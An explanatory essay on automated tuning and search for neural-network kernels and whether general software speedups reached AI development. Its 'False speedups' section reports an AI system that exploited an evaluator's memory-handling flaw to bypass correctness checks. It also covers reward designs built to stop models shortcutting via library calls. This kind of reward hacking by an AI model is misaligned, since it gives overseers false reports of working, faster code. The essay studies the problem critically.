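The Nature paper claims that sorting three numbers takes at least 17 instructions. Neri's two shorter programs contradict this, but one has a loop, and the other reads from a table and does arithmetic with the carry flag. Ullrich and Hack replied that the claim holds for programs made only of copies, comparisons and conditional moves, which they presume is the set Mankowitz and colleagues searched. The shortest such programs have 11 instructions, or 17 counting loads and stores.

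They also searched for a program that sorts four numbers in 19 instructions. The search covered all the possibilities in two weeks and found no such program, so they concluded that the minimum is 20, or 28 with loads and stores. An ordinary sorting network already has that length, which would explain why AlphaDev couldn't shorten it. However, their count of 10⁴⁰ possible programs implies only one spare register. One of AlphaDev's published four-number programs uses two, so the search may not rule out a shorter program with a second spare register.

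## How was code search turned on neural networks themselves?

AlphaDev's sorting routines were for ordinary software, and any help they gave AI was incidental. Other searches were designed to speed up neural networks, because a faster network costs less to train and run. Networks also suit automatic search because they spend most of their time in a few kinds of operation, contain few branches, and may run the same code billions of times.

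### From a network to kernels

Neural networks process tensors, which are numerical arrays with any number of dimensions. A matrix is a two-dimensional tensor. A programmer describes the network in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, which can represent it as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as matrix multiplication, and each edge is a tensor that passes from one operation to the next. To run the graph on a GPU, the framework matches each node or group of nodes to a kernel, a function that many GPU cores run at once on different parts of the data.

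A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each column, and replaces negative numbers with zero (an operation called ReLU). Suppose the result is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of two-byte numbers, which takes up 33.6 megabytes. With three separate kernels, the multiplication writes the result to the GPU's main memory, and the other two each read it and write it back, which moves 168 megabytes in total. A fused kernel does all three steps before it writes anything, so it moves only 33.6 megabytes of results. In *TVM*, Chen, Moreau and colleagues (2018) measured speedups of 1.2 to 2 times from fusion on an Nvidia Titan X.

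Frameworks got most of their kernels from libraries that chip makers tuned by hand, such as Nvidia's cuDNN. A library can't contain every useful fused kernel, because the number of versions multiplies with each new operation, number format, memory layout and type of chip. If a fused kernel was missing, the framework had to run the operations separately or use slow code for the fused version. Researchers kept inventing operations and companies kept building chips for them, so the backlog of missing kernels grew.

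### What TVM and AutoTVM took from Halide

TVM is a compiler that generates these kernels instead of looking them up. It uses the separation of algorithm from schedule that came from Halide, so the programmer gives only a formula for each entry of the output. Chen and colleagues added scheduling steps that neural network hardware needs. One lets a group of GPU threads load data into their shared memory together, and another replaces a small block of loops, such as an 8-by-8 matrix multiplication, with a single hardware instruction.

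AutoTVM, TVM's first autotuner, chooses the schedule. For each kind of operation, an expert writes a template that fixes the general structure of the loops and leaves blanks for settings such as tile sizes. *Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) reports that the blanks for one GPU operation can be filled in billions of ways.

AutoTVM searches by alternating between predictions and measurements. It runs 128 random walks through the possible settings, guided by a cost model much as STOKE's cost function guides its edits. It then times a batch of 64 programs, mostly the ones the model ranks highest, plus a few random ones in case the model is wrong. It adds the timings to the training data, retrains the model, and repeats the cycle. AutoTVM can start with no data and learn about the operation it is tuning, whereas Halide's 2019 autoscheduler learned from random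 programs in advance.

As with Halide's 2019 model, only the ranking matters, so training looks at pairs of programs. If *d* is the predicted time of the slower program minus the predicted time of the faster one, the penalty for the pair is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-d}\right)$$

With the right order and a gap of 2, the penalty is 0.13. With the wrong order and the same gap, it is 2.13.

On convolutions, the operations that slide small filters across an image, AutoTVM found code about twice as fast as random search did on the Titan X. Reusing data from convolutions it had already tuned made the search 2 to 10 times as fast. In tests on the Titan X, a small ARM processor and a mobile GPU, whole networks ran 1.2 to 3.8 times as fast as they did with the frameworks of 2018 and their hand-tuned libraries. Part of the gain came from fusion, which the fixed libraries often couldn't support.

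### Ansor samples whole programs

AutoTVM still needed experts to write the templates. By 2020, TVM's templates took up more than 15,000 lines of code, and a search could find only programs whose structure the template's writer had included. *Ansor* (Zheng, Jia and colleagues, 2020) replaced the templates with general rules.

Halide's autoscheduler also works without templates, but it compares unfinished programs, a practice ProTuner's developers had criticized. To test how much this matters, Zheng and colleagues trained a cost model on 20,000 complete programs, then used it to predict which of two incomplete ones would end up faster. The model did no better than chance when few of the decisions had been made, but its accuracy rose steadily as the programs neared completion.

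Ansor therefore compares only complete programs. It first applies its rules to produce sketches, usually fewer than ten, that each fix a loop structure but no sizes. For instance, one rule tiles an operation that reuses its data, and another fuses it with the operation that follows. Ansor then completes a sketch with random choices.

Multiplying two 512-by-512 matrices shows how much a single sketch covers. The standard sketch for ordinary processors splits the row loop and the column loop into four levels each, and the loop over products into two. Since 512 is 2⁹, splitting a loop means distributing nine factors of two among its levels. There are 220 ways to do this with four levels and 10 with two, which gives

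$$220 \times 220 \times 10 = 484{,}000$$

combinations of tile sizes. Ansor also has to choose which loops to unroll, divide among cores or run with vector instructions.

Random programs are rarely fast, so Ansor improves them by evolution. It makes random changes to programs, favouring those that its cost model rates highly. To change a tile size, it moves a factor from one level of a loop to another. A loop of 512 split as 8 × 4 × 4 × 4 might become 16 × 2 × 4 × 4, which still covers all 512 passes, so the program stays correct. Ansor can also combine two programs by taking the schedule for each operation from one or the other. It times the most promising results, retrains its model and repeats the process, as AutoTVM does.

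A network has many parts to tune, and some matter more than others. ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, has 29 distinct ones. If part *i* appears *w*ᵢ times and its best version so far takes time *g*ᵢ, the network takes about

$$\sum_i w_i\, g_i$$

Saving 0.1 milliseconds on a part that appears six times therefore saves 0.6 milliseconds in total. Before each round, Ansor estimates which part would reduce the total time most if given another batch of trials. The early estimates are optimistic for slow parts, so Ansor works on them early. If the trials stop helping, it moves on to other parts.

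Zheng and colleagues compared Ansor with the best alternative for each of five networks. Ansor was up to 3.8 times as fast on an Intel server processor, up to 2.6 times on the ARM processor of a Raspberry Pi, and up to 1.7 times on an Nvidia V100 GPU. It did especially well on an image generator with an unusual type of convolution, where it found a way to skip multiplications by zero. On standard networks it often only matched the libraries or AutoTVM. The tests used only 32-bit numbers, so they did not use the V100's special matrix units, which take 16-bit inputs.

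Ansor's bigger savings were in search time. On the Intel processor, AutoTVM took 10.9 hours to tune ResNet-50, and Ansor produced equally fast code in 76 minutes. For BERT, a language network, the times were 3.3 hours and under 5 minutes. A full search with Ansor still took several hours per network. Ansor's larger search space also mattered a great deal. In tests on a small image network, restricting Ansor to programs like those in AutoTVM's templates slowed the final code more than any other change the team tried.

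### Replacing parts of the graph

TVM and Ansor change the schedule for a formula but keep the formula itself, even when an equivalent one would take far less arithmetic. For example, if A and B are 1,000-by-1,000 matrices and C is a column of 1,000 numbers, computing (AB)C takes about a billion multiplications, while A(BC) takes two million and gives the same answer, apart from rounding.

Frameworks handled such cases with hand-written rules. TensorFlow had 155 of them in 2019, in about 53,000 lines of code. *TASO* (Jia, Padon and colleagues, 2019) generated the rules automatically. Alex Aiken, a member of the team, had earlier worked on STOKE and on the database of stored rewrites for processor instructions. TASO applies the database idea to graphs of tensor operations.

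TASO builds every graph of up to four operations from a list of about a dozen, runs each graph on the same random inputs, and turns the outputs into a short number called a fingerprint. Graphs with different fingerprints can't be equivalent, so TASO only compares those that match. ReLU outputs zero so often that many graphs would match for uninteresting reasons, so during this step TASO replaces it with the formula *x*(*x* + 1) + 1, which rarely gives zero.

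This produced 28,744 candidate rules in about five minutes. Most were special cases of others, and removing them left 743. A theorem prover then checked the rules against 43 basic facts about the operations, such as (AB)C = A(BC). People had written and reviewed these facts, and the proofs hold only if the facts are correct. The checks found several errors in the team's descriptions of the operations and in the program that generated the rules.

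TASO speeds up a network by trying the rules wherever they fit. It times each operation once and estimates a graph's running time by adding up those of its operations. Like STOKE, it accepts some changes for the worse, keeping graphs that are up to 5% slower than the best so far. Each search took less than ten minutes.

Jia and colleagues measured how much faster five networks ran on a V100, one input at a time, than with the best existing system that used the same source of kernels:

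| Network | Speedup with Nvidia's library | Speedup with TVM's kernels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| NasNet-A | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| NasRNN | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| BERT | 1.4 | 1.1 |

TASO gained almost nothing on ResNet-50, the network that engineers had worked on most. Its largest gain was on ResNeXt-50, which splits some layers into 32 small convolutions. TensorFlow ran these one at a time, which wasted time launching kernels. Nvidia's TensorRT ran all 32 in one kernel, which needed too much cache. TASO used four kernels with eight convolutions each. Engineers can easily add this grouping by hand once they have seen it, so TASO's main advantage was on networks that nobody had yet optimized.

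### Mirage searches inside the kernel

TASO rearranges existing kernels but can't create new ones. *Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to what happens inside them. It represents a program as a graph of kernels. It can expand a kernel into a smaller graph of the work that each block of threads does, and fuse some of those steps into work for single threads. One search can then change the formula, the schedule and the division into kernels together.

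The benefit is clearest for RMSNorm, a step in many language models that keeps numbers in a convenient range. It multiplies each input *x*ᵢ by a learned constant *g*ᵢ and divides by *r*, the square root of the average squared input. A matrix multiplication with weights *w*ᵢₖ usually follows. Existing systems ran two kernels, because the division needs *r* and the program can't know *r* until it has read every input. But *r* is the same for every term, so the division can wait:

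$$\sum_i \frac{x_i\, g_i}{r}\, w_{ik} \;=\; \frac{1}{r}\sum_i x_i\, g_i\, w_{ik}$$

With inputs of 1 and 7, constants of 1, and weights of 2 and 3, the average square is 25, so *r* = 5. Dividing by *r* first gives 0.2 × 2 + 1.4 × 3 = 4.6, and dividing last gives the same result, (2 + 21)/5 = 4.6. Dividing last lets a single kernel add up the squares and the products in the same pass over the inputs. Mirage found this version, which ran 1.9 times as fast as existing hand-written kernels on Nvidia's A100 GPU and 1.6 times as fast on the newer H100.

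The search space is enormous, so Mirage drops an unfinished graph if its result could not form part of the required formula. For RMSNorm, a search with up to six operations per block took 16 seconds with this rule and five and a half hours without it. The best version needs 11 operations. A search with that limit took 28 seconds with the rule and was still running after ten hours without it.

Mirage checks candidates with whole-number arithmetic modulo a prime, which has no rounding. Modulo 227, for example, dividing by 5 means multiplying by 91, because 5 × 91 = 455, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 227. Both calculations above then give exactly 50. Wu and colleagues proved that enough random tests make the chance of accepting a wrong program as small as desired, if the programs are built from additions, multiplications, divisions and a limited use of exponentials. Their implementation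 runs only one test, with small primes, so it doesn't provide that guarantee. They had seen no wrong program pass, and planned a stricter check of the final result. The method also excludes programs that use ReLU.

Mirage's kernels ran 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as those of the best existing system on six building blocks of recent networks. Four complete models ran 1.1 to 1.9 times as fast with Mirage's kernels as with PyTorch's usual ones. A search took up to four hours.

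Mirage rediscovered FlashAttention, a well-known kernel that experts had designed by hand for attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. It also found versions up to 2.2 times as fast for a newer type of attention, partly because it searched for a better way to divide the work instead of using a fixed rule. For a single input, TensorRT's kernel divided the work into 16 blocks, although the A100 has 108 processors to run them.

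### Autotuning in everyday use

Google runs this kind of search on its own AI workloads. Its XLA compiler turns neural networks into code for TPUs, making choices mainly by rules of thumb, and an autotuner searches for better ones. *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units* (2020) reports that a kernel can have up to 500,000 valid tile sizes, and that a program can have up to 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to fuse its operations.

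According to *TpuGraphs* (Phothilimthana, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2023), the tile-size tuner works every day on the kernels that Google's TPUs run most and saves about 2% of all TPU computing time. A neural network picks the most promising sizes and the tuner times only those, which makes the search about 20 times as fast.

A second tuner works on whole graphs and mainly chooses how to lay out each tensor in memory. These choices depend on one another because the best layout for one operation may be wrong for the next, and converting between layouts takes time. This tuner made some heavily used models 10 to 20% faster, but it needs at least a few hours per graph.

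Those models were probably among the better cases. *A Flexible Approach to Autotuning Multi-Pass Machine Learning Compilers* (Ilbeyi, Roune and colleagues, 2021) describes an autotuner that adjusts several stages of XLA together. An abstract for an invited talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, reports an average gain of 5% over XLA alone across 150 models, though the best ran 2.4 times as fast. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) likewise notes that a single optimization rarely changes the efficiency of Google's whole TPU fleet by much. Google has still kept investing in the method. *CATWILD* (2026) describes a system that finds jobs worth tuning across the fleet and tunes them automatically. The search runs separately, so users don't wait for it.

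Outside Google, many developers use autotuning through PyTorch and Triton, a language for GPU kernels that OpenAI released in 2021. A Triton programmer can list several block sizes and other settings for a kernel. The first time the program runs the kernel on inputs of a new size, Triton times each setting and then reuses the fastest. PyTorch's compiler generates Triton code, and in its "max-autotune" mode it times several versions of a matrix multiplication against the one in Nvidia's library. This search is similar to the one ATLAS did in the 1990s, but its list of candidates is shorter and includes an expert's kernel.

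### Language models propose the code

All these tuners depend on people to define the search space as templates, rules or a list of operations. A language model can write a kernel in ordinary code, so nobody has to list the possible designs in advance. The rest of the method is much the same. A fixed program, the evaluator, compiles each candidate, checks its output against a trusted version's, and times it. The language model then uses the results to write the next candidates.

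Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the tool behind Magellan's inlining rules, brought this approach to the training of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. In May 2025 the company reported that AlphaEvolve had written a new rule for choosing tile sizes in a matrix multiplication kernel, the same kind of problem that ATLAS worked on. The evaluator timed each rule on real TPUs, using matrix shapes from actual use, and half the shapes were kept back for a final test. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time:

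$$p\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.053$$

AlphaEvolve sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's candidate programs, so they slightly sped up the training of their own successors.

KernelBench, which Stanford researchers published in 2025, became a common test of this skill. It gives a model a piece of PyTorch code and asks for a faster GPU version. Level 1 has single operations and level 2 has short sequences that a kernel could fuse. Ou, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *MaxCode*, used it to compare several ways of searching with a language model:

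| Method | Median speedup, level 1 | Median speedup, level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 attempts | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Repeated improvement of the fastest correct version | 2.49 | 1.45 |
| The same, with MaxCode's additions | 3.17 | 1.61 |

MaxCode has a second language model turn the raw test results into advice, such as what is probably slowing the kernel down. It also tells the first model the best speedup so far. Both additions seem to help, but most of the improvement came from feeding measurements back to the model. Without them, sixty-four attempts hardly beat the original code.

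A median speedup of 3.17 times on single operations is surprisingly high, since PyTorch already passes many of them to tuned libraries. The baseline is the benchmark's PyTorch code, which may not be the fastest version available. KernelBench also checks each kernel on only a few random inputs of one fixed size.

Measured speed can also be the reward for training the model itself. In *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mikasa, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters to write code that multiplies 256-by-256 matrices on a supercomputer. Correct code earned a reward equal to its speed. Code that gave wrong answers lost 10 points and code that didn't compile lost 40, so the model was penalized less for coming closer. Code that called a BLAS library lost 100 points, because the model could otherwise have gotten fast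 multiplication without writing it.

In the best run with fixed instructions, the top speed jumped from 54 to 225 billion operations per second near the end of training. The model had settled on the loop order *i*, *k*, *j*, the fastest one in Leiserson's lecture, and left the vector instructions to the compiler, after its own attempts to write them had often given wrong results. The best code from this experiment reached 231 billion operations per second, about 9% of the machine's theoretical peak. Such small matrices give 40 cores little work to share, but the model was still rediscovering techniques that PHiPAC's developers knew in 1997.

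### False speedups

A language model can write almost any code, so it can find mistakes in the evaluator that a tuner that only adjusts tile sizes could never reach. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had made common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Outside programmers soon found kernels that were wrong, or slower than the originals. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluator's memory handling, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

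Even an evaluator without such a flaw can miss errors. Mikasa and colleagues compare 105 of the 65,536 entries in each result with the output of OpenBLAS. A program that got a random 1% of the entries wrong would pass about 35% of the time. Checking every entry would be easy at this size. AlphaEvolve's evaluator also tested the FlashAttention kernel on random inputs, but human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input.

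Timing measurements can also be wrong. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, cite an earlier benchmark in which identical code appeared to run 1.91 times as fast as itself. They studied programming-contest problems rather than GPU kernels, but faced the same difficulty. Their original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so a brief interruption could determine which program looked faster. When they timed unchanged programs on the machines that were also training the model, a program's rank among human solutions shifted by 41 percentage points on average.

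Simply adding running time to the reward achieved almost nothing. Chambon and colleagues wrote larger tests, moved the timing to separate machines, and gave no credit for speed unless the answer was correct. They then measured how often a model with 32 billion parameters wrote a correct program that ranked among the fastest 30% of human solutions. The share was 13.7% after training for correctness alone and 30.9% with the new tests and rewards.

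## Did speedups made for other purposes reach AI, and could that have been prevented?

Some speedups made for other purposes did reach AI. Early deep learning software could use ATLAS to multiply matrices, Facebook sped up image networks with a general-purpose Fourier transform library, and the TVM compiler took ideas and code from Halide. Most of the documented gains were small, either because AI developers had another option that was nearly as good or because the faster routine took up little of their computing time. The tools' developers could have limited this spillover by choosing other targets, keeping their methods secret or writing stricter licences, but most of these limits would have harmed scientists and ordinary programmers more than they harmed AI companies.

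### Matrix libraries in early deep learning

Neural networks were among the first uses of automatically tuned matrix code. In the 1997 poster *PHiPAC*, Bilmes, Asanović and colleagues used PHiPAC, the forerunner of ATLAS, to train a small network on speech data. A network that learns from one example at a time multiplies a matrix of weights by a vector, which gains little from tuning. Processing several examples before updating the weights turns this calculation into a matrix multiplication, which PHiPAC could speed up.

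The network processed examples faster in larger groups, but it needed more passes through the data to reach the same accuracy. Groups of four worked best, and the network reached every error level in the test sooner with them than with single examples. The people who tuned the routine wanted to train networks with it, so this was not quite spillover.

ATLAS is a clearer case, since its developers wrote it as a general linear algebra library. Caffe, a deep learning framework from Berkeley that many researchers used in the mid-2010s, needs a BLAS library for its matrix and vector calculations. Caffe's *Installation* guide lists three options: ATLAS, which is the default because it is free and open source, Intel's MKL, and OpenBLAS. Anyone who kept the default therefore ran neural networks on code that an automatic search had tuned.

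But Caffe did not depend on ATLAS. According to another version of the guide, Caffe's developers originally built it with MKL, and Caffe's instructions for Ubuntu Linux recommend OpenBLAS or MKL for better performance on ordinary processors. Without ATLAS, users would have installed one of these, and their networks would probably have run faster. ATLAS mainly saved them money and trouble, because MKL was a commercial product and OpenBLAS could take more effort to install.

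ATLAS mattered even less for large networks. The Berkeley team tested Caffe on Nvidia GPUs, and Caffe's installation guide recommends cuDNN, Nvidia's library for neural networks, for the fastest speed. ATLAS generates code for CPUs, so it could not speed up work on GPUs.

ATLAS was also one option among several in other AI software. The *External matrix libraries* page for Kaldi, a speech recognition toolkit, lists it as an option, but MKL is the default. The build script for Apache MXNet, another deep learning framework, can select MKL automatically when it finds a copy on the machine.

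### Fourier transforms for image networks

Image networks spend much of their time on convolutions, which slide small filters across an image. A program can get the same answer by taking the Fourier transforms of the image and the filter, multiplying the matching entries, and transforming the product back. Mathieu, Henaff and LeCun (2013), in *Fast Training of Convolutional Networks through FFTs*, used this method to train networks on GPUs, in some cases more than ten times as fast as existing programs.

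Vasilache, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Fast Convolutional Nets With fbfft*, developed the method further at Facebook. Their first version used two of Nvidia's general-purpose libraries, cuFFT for the transforms and cuBLAS for the multiplications. Suppose a layer of the network processes *S* images at once, with *f* input channels and *f*′ output channels, on images of side *n* with filters of side *k*. Leaving out constant factors, the amounts of work are

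$$\text{direct: } S f f' n^2 k^2, \qquad \text{Fourier: } S f f' n^2 + (Sf + ff' + Sf')\, n^2 \log_2 n$$

The last term, which covers the transforms, is fairly small because the program transforms each image channel once and reuses the result for every filter. The filter's size appears only in the formula for the direct method.

One layer in Facebook's tests processed 128 images of 64 by 64 pixels, with 64 channels in and out and 9 by 9 filters. The formulas give 174 billion steps for the direct method and 2.7 billion for the Fourier method, a ratio of about 66. In the tests, the Fourier method ran 7.6 to 12.5 times as fast as cuDNN, depending on the stage of training. With 3 by 3 filters, the direct method would need only 19 billion steps. In tests with filters of that size, the Fourier method was usually slower than cuDNN, because padding images, moving data and starting kernels took more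 time than the reduced arithmetic saved.

The gain also depends on what else was available. Vasilache and colleagues timed all the convolutional layers of two well-known networks, in milliseconds:

| Network | Fourier method with cuFFT | cuDNN | cuda-convnet2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 284 | 469 | 307 |
| OverFeat (fast version) | 1,234 | 1,601 | 1,283 |

The Fourier method cut the time by 39% on AlexNet and 23% on OverFeat compared with cuDNN, but by only 7% and 4% compared with cuda-convnet2, free code written for neural networks. Both networks therefore gained much less from Nvidia's Fourier library than the artificial layer with the largest speedup in the tests, which ran 23.5 times faster with 13×13 filters. Later image networks mostly used 3×3 filters, which suit the method least.

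Facebook then replaced cuFFT with its own library, fbfft, which made convolutions with 3-by-3 filters 1.5 times as fast on average. Engineers wrote fbfft for neural networks, so its speed doesn't count as spillover. They needed it because Nvidia had designed cuFFT for larger transforms than neural networks use, and because they could not change cuFFT's code. For example, cuFFT needs a separate, padded copy of each image, while fbfft fills in the zeros as it reads the image. Vasilache and colleagues note that Halide uses the same technique in the code it generates.

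FFTW had a more distant influence. According to the manual *CUFFT Library* (2007), Nvidia modelled cuFFT's interface, including its reusable plans, on FFTW's. Similarly, the first time Facebook's convolution code ran a problem of a new size, it timed up to a few dozen ways of solving it and stored the fastest. For one layer with 13-by-13 images, it padded one side to 14, a choice that the team thought hard to guess. The practice of timing options on the machine had spread to AI software, though without any of FFTW's code.

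### From Halide to compilers for AI

TVM, the compiler that generates kernels for neural networks, took the idea of a separate schedule from Halide. According to the project's introductory page, *Open Machine Learning Compiler Framework*, part of TVM's internal language and the module that simplifies arithmetic also came from Halide. TVM's developers also adapted parts of Halide's process for turning a schedule into ordinary loops.

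*Tensor Comprehensions* (2018) describes another such system, which turns short mathematical formulas into GPU code for machine learning. The system combined parts of Halide with a polyhedral compiler, which represents the passes of a loop as points in a geometric shape and works out which reorderings are safe. *Composable and Modular Code Generation in MLIR* (2022) reports the developers' finding that a simple genetic search over a few settings worked well when memory speed was the limit. When arithmetic was the limit, the system fell short because it could not model registers and vector instructions in enough detail. MLIR, a newer set of compiler components, was a response to problems like this one.

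People also carried methods into AI, as Alex Aiken did from superoptimizers to TASO. The spread of methods was probably the most important route, because ideas, unlike tuned code, are not tied to one processor. TVM's speedups on whole networks were far larger than what cuFFT saved on AlexNet, but Halide deserves only part of the credit. TVM's developers also drew on Loopy, a tool for transforming loops, and Theano, an older library for neural networks. They had to write the GPU features and the autotuner themselves, and they have since redesigned TVM so often that it differs drastically from the first version. Without Halide, they might have needed more time to reach a similar design, but nobody has estimated how much.

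### Compilers and standard libraries

Nearly all software depends on compilers and standard libraries, so improvements to them reach AI even when nobody intends it. Nvidia's *EULA* (2026), the licence for its CUDA tools, lists LLVM among the components from other developers. Some of LLVM's rules came from the superoptimizer Souper and apply to any processor, so a rule added for ordinary programs could also shorten a GPU program. The benefit is probably small, because such a rule typically saves one simple instruction, while a large network spends most of its time multiplying matrices.

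The sorting routines from AlphaDev, DeepMind's reinforcement learning system, followed the same route. Mankowitz and Michi wrote that millions of developers and companies "now use it on AI applications" in areas such as cloud computing, online shopping and supply chain management. They did not say how much faster any of these applications became. Their claim about use is plausible, because programs that use LLVM's C++ library get the new code automatically. But by the time they wrote this, a faulty test had probably switched off the routines for the most common kind of sort.

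An illustration with an invented share shows how small the benefit could be. Suppose that sorting takes up 1% of a job's running time, and that the new routines cut the time for long sorts by 1.7%, the figure DeepMind gives for lists of more than 250,000 items. The job then saves

$$1\% \times 1.7\% = 0.017\%$$

For a 90-day job, this is about 22 minutes. Even a sort that took no time would save only 1%. AlphaEvolve's rule for a matrix kernel saved a share of Gemini's training time almost 60 times as large as the share the new sort saves in this illustration.

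For training a large network, 1% is probably too high. The library's sort runs on the CPU, while the GPU does most of the computation. If the CPU is preparing the next batch of data while the GPU is busy, finishing earlier doesn't shorten training. Sorting may matter more in other parts of AI development, such as cleaning a large collection of text before training.

The total saving is small even across many users. Mankowitz and Michi point out that programs run such sorting routines trillions of times a day. At about 24 nanoseconds saved per sort of five integers, ten trillion sorts would save 240,000 seconds, or about a day's work for three processor cores.

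Protocol Buffers are a similar case. AlphaDev found a faster way to decode whole numbers in this data format. The installation guide for Caffe, a neural network framework, lists the format's software as a requirement, so faster decoding could in principle help Caffe. But decoding whole numbers is a tiny part of training an image network.

### Speedups that did not carry over

STOKE's best-known result, the Montgomery multiplication routine for encryption, was of almost no use to AI. Neural networks work mostly with short, approximate numbers and don't need exact arithmetic on very large ones. An AI company's servers encrypt their traffic, but faster encryption doesn't make a model better or cheaper to train.

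Code tuned for one kind of hardware also performs poorly on another. FFTW's plans lost speed even when moved from one ordinary processor to another, and a GPU is so different that the block sizes ATLAS finds are no help. On a GPU, fbfft assigns a transform of up to 32 numbers to a group of 32 threads that work in step and pass values directly to one another. FFTW has no equivalent design.

The general idea of splitting a large problem into small pieces that fit in fast memory did reach AI. Vasilache and colleagues used it to design fbfft, and they cite the 2001 analysis of matrix multiplication by Gunnels and colleagues.

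PyTorch, today's main AI framework, makes little use of FFTW's own code. Its announcement *The torch.fft module* names MKL as its Fourier library for Intel processors and cuFFT for Nvidia GPUs. For machines without MKL, such as those with ARM processors or Apple's M1 chip, *Add PocketFFT support* brought in PocketFFT, which does no timed search. As with ATLAS, hardware makers' libraries took over the work that mattered most to AI.

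### Is spillover unavoidable?

One could argue that faster software reaches AI whatever its developers intend. AI uses the same basic operations as other software, anyone can copy code almost for free, and researchers publish their methods, so others can write their own versions of code they can't copy.

AI and other software both use matrix multiplication, but many other operations are not shared between them. The economics paper *General purpose technologies 'Engines of growth'?* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) describes technologies that many industries use, that keep improving, and that make further invention in those industries more worthwhile. A matrix library fits this description well. The many uses of ATLAS justified years of work on it, and that breadth also made it useful to Caffe. Montgomery multiplication has fewer uses, and the filters in a camera program have fewer still.

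Copying a speedup can take further work. People had to translate AlphaDev's routines before LLVM could use them, and TVM's developers had to add a great deal to what they took from Halide. Licences also blocked some copying, as with FFTW.

The point about published methods is the best supported. Nvidia could imitate FFTW's interface without using its code. Nvidia kept its own code closed, but Facebook could still write a faster transform than Nvidia's from the open literature. However, researchers can choose not to publish, and many organizations lack the experts needed to rewrite a library.

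Given these premises, any widely useful speedup will very likely bring some benefit to AI, though not necessarily a large one. For the benefit to be large, the routine must also take up much of AI's computing time, run on the hardware that AI uses, and beat the best alternative by a wide margin. Convolutions on AlexNet met the first two conditions, but the gain over cuda-convnet2 was 7%.

The premises also leave open whether one developer's choice could make a difference. That depends largely on the alternatives. If Whaley and Dongarra had never released ATLAS, Caffe's users would have turned to MKL or OpenBLAS, so AI would have lost little. But people who needed fast matrix multiplication on cheap Linux machines in 1998 had no such alternative and would have lost a lot. Withholding a speedup slows AI most when nothing similar exists, which is also when it does the most harm to everyone else.

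### What could have limited it, and at what cost?

The choice of target probably has the largest effect. A team that speeds up encryption or photo editing helps AI much less than one that speeds up matrix multiplication. This fits Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes advanced AI as a collection of specialized services, including some for AI research, instead of a single agent. If AI progress comes from automating separate tasks, people can decide which ones to automate and for whom. Developers can avoid a narrow target such as neural network kernels with almost no harm to other users. But if they had avoided matrix multiplication, physicists and engineers would have been left with slow programs, and AI developers could still have gotten most of the benefit elsewhere.

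Keeping source code secret can delay the spread of speedups to AI, but it holds back small users for longer than large AI companies. Nvidia keeps the source code of cuFFT and cuBLAS closed, which prevented Facebook from removing unnecessary copying and rearranging of data. Facebook had the resources to write a replacement, fbfft, which it released as open source. A physics group with the same problem might have had to accept the slower library.

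Licences had a similar effect in FFTW's case. FFTW (1997) was at first free only for non-commercial use, and companies paid MIT a small fee to include it in a product. From version 1.3, Frigo and Johnson (2014) explain in *FFTW FAQ*, they released it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a program containing FFTW to release that program's source code too. Companies that don't want to do so can buy a different licence from MIT. MIT allowed the GPL release only after Frigo and Johnson convinced it that its licence income would not suffer.

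The GPL could do little to keep FFTW out of AI. It doesn't restrict what people use the software for, and a company that runs FFTW only on its own servers doesn't have to publish its code. A company that sells a product containing FFTW can pay for a different licence. The GPL mainly kept out free projects with more permissive licences. In *license for djbfft?*, Jones (2002) wrote that SciPy, a scientific package for Python, would have made FFTW its standard Fourier library if not for the GPL. SciPy's developers instead combined two other libraries and got about the same speed or better at most transform lengths.

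The disadvantage grew as computers gained more cores. According to *Revamp scipy.fftpack*, a later project proposal, FFTW and MKL could spread a transform over several cores and cuFFT could use a GPU, but SciPy could not include any of them because of their licences. The proposed solution was to let users connect a library they had installed themselves. NumPy faced the same restriction. In the discussion of *Add pocketfft sources to numpy for testing, benchmarks, etc* (mreineck, 2018), the change that brought PocketFFT to NumPy, a maintainer ruled out using even FFTW's benchmark scripts because of the GPL. NumPy's users still got a better Fourier transform without FFTW's code, as PocketFFT was much faster than NumPy's old code for lists whose length is a prime number.

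Nvidia's terms are stricter. Its CUDA licence lets developers write applications only for systems with Nvidia GPUs, and forbids them to take apart the compiled output to run it on other hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* reports that the second rule appeared in the terms installed with version 11.6 and later. The rule seemed to target ZLUDA, a project for running CUDA programs on other chips, and some Chinese GPU makers. These terms mainly affect people who want to use cheaper or different chips, whether for AI or anything else, and don't slow AI developers who already own Nvidia GPUs.

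A developer could go further and write a licence that forbids use in AI. But the standard definition of open source doesn't allow licences to restrict the field of use, so projects such as LLVM could not accept the code, and their users outside AI would lose it too. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a company was using a sorting routine or a matrix library inside its own data centres.

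Developers can also release code for only one kind of hardware. If DeepMind had published AlphaDev's sorting routines only as x86 assembly, phones with ARM processors could not have used them. This restriction keeps a speedup from AI only when AI runs on other hardware. A routine that works only on ordinary processors does little to speed up training on GPUs, but one that works only on the latest Nvidia GPU may help AI companies more than anyone else, because they own so many of them.

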